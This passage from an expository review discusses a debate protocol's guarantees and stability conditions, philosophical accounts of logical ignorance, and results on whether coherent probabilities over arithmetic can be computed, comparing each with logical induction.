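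In the factoring example, suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Bob can give a 90% chance to each claim that a range contains no factor, while also saying that exactly one of the ten claims is false. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has answered her argument without factoring N.

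Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. If Alice is honest, can answer every claim in her argument, and her argument is stable enough, she earns at least a certain amount on average, whatever Bob does. For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob with only moderately more computing power can limit her earnings to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This second guarantee doesn't need stable arguments, but it holds only on average over the questions.

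An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cannot greatly change its conclusion. More exactly, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fixed ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning the claim requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ = 4. With d rounds, Alice is guaranteed 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and three rounds.

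The method is less suited to mathematical proofs. If a proof has q steps and an error in any one of them invalidates it, then ρ = q, and most of the advantage over simpler forms of debate disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims by computer in Lean and using debate for claims that depend on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The computation Bob needs also grows quickly with q, the number of parts per step. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The proof builds Bob by correcting his probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. So it shows that a good estimator exists and isn't too large, but researchers would still have to find one through training.

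Three new co-authors found an error in the main theorem and corrected it in the revised version of July 2026. The original defined stability with conditional probabilities, while the revision uses the separate probability that each part is wrong. The paper builds on outcome indistinguishability and does not cite logical induction, although the paper's Bob, like a logical inductor, has to set prices that a limited opponent cannot beat.

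### Coherence and computation in philosophy

Philosophers meanwhile asked what should replace logical omniscience, and whether a computable substitute exists. Richard Pettigrew's *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021) develops Hacking's idea that a person's probabilities need to be coherent only over the worlds she has not ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. Someone who has not computed a digit of pi can consider ten worlds, one for each value, and give each a probability of 10%. If she then proves that the digit is not a 7, she removes that world, and the probability of each of the other nine rises to about 11%.

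Logical induction uses a similar set of worlds to value a trader's shares. Pettigrew mainly asks what makes logical ignorance rational and how a person should learn from a new logical fact. He still holds that an ideal agent with unlimited computation and memory should be logically omniscient. Coherence over the remaining worlds, like Hacking's proposal, leaves open which probabilities a person should start with.

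*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies how hard it is to compute probabilities that satisfy the demands of logic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted probabilities for the sentences of a language rich enough for science, in a form that a learning machine could use. Mercier and colleagues take this to mean that the language must include arithmetic and that the probabilities must be computable, or at least definable by a formula of arithmetic.

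The framework that Gaifman developed with Marc Snir fails even the weaker test of definability. It gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one 0. A formula that defined these probabilities would therefore also define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved no formula of arithmetic can do.

The problem remains even if the reasoner must be certain only of what Peano arithmetic can prove, provided one keeps another of Gaifman's rules. This rule says that the probability of "some number has property F" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "some number up to n has property F". Suppose F is the property of being a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A finite calculation settles whether any particular number is a counterexample. If there are none, "some number up to n is a counterexample" has probability 0 for every n, and so does the claim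 that any counterexample exists. The reasoner must then be certain of Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, even if nobody can prove it. The same reasoning extends to more complicated sentences, so every true sentence of arithmetic must again have probability 1.

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop that rule and keep only the two conditions for coherent probabilities from *Inductive Coherence*, with Peano arithmetic as the axioms. Some probabilities that meet these conditions are definable, and a program can produce guesses that converge to them, but no program can compute them to a known accuracy.

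The proof is by contradiction. A program that could compute coherent probabilities could also be used to go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above 0. Continued forever, this would produce a complete and consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any program that does this.

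This doesn't contradict logical induction, because a logical inductor is coherent only in the limit. A program can compute the inductor's probabilities on any given day, so by this theorem those probabilities cannot be coherent. The limiting probabilities are coherent, but no program can compute them. They must also break Gaifman's rule about "some number".

If a program can only approach a probability in the limit, Mercier and colleagues consider that probability useless to finite people, because nobody can tell how far the current guess is from the final value. The same objection applies to logical inductors, because their guarantees have no deadline. But the theorem doesn't prevent a logical inductor from learning base rates and predicting theorems before they are proved, even before its probabilities reach their limit.

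Mercier and colleagues end their paper by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense learns logic. One suggestion is to require only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" becomes certain of B. The paper does not cite logical induction, which had already given one answer. Logical induction computes probabilities each day and updates them with each new proof, but they are incoherent on every finite day.
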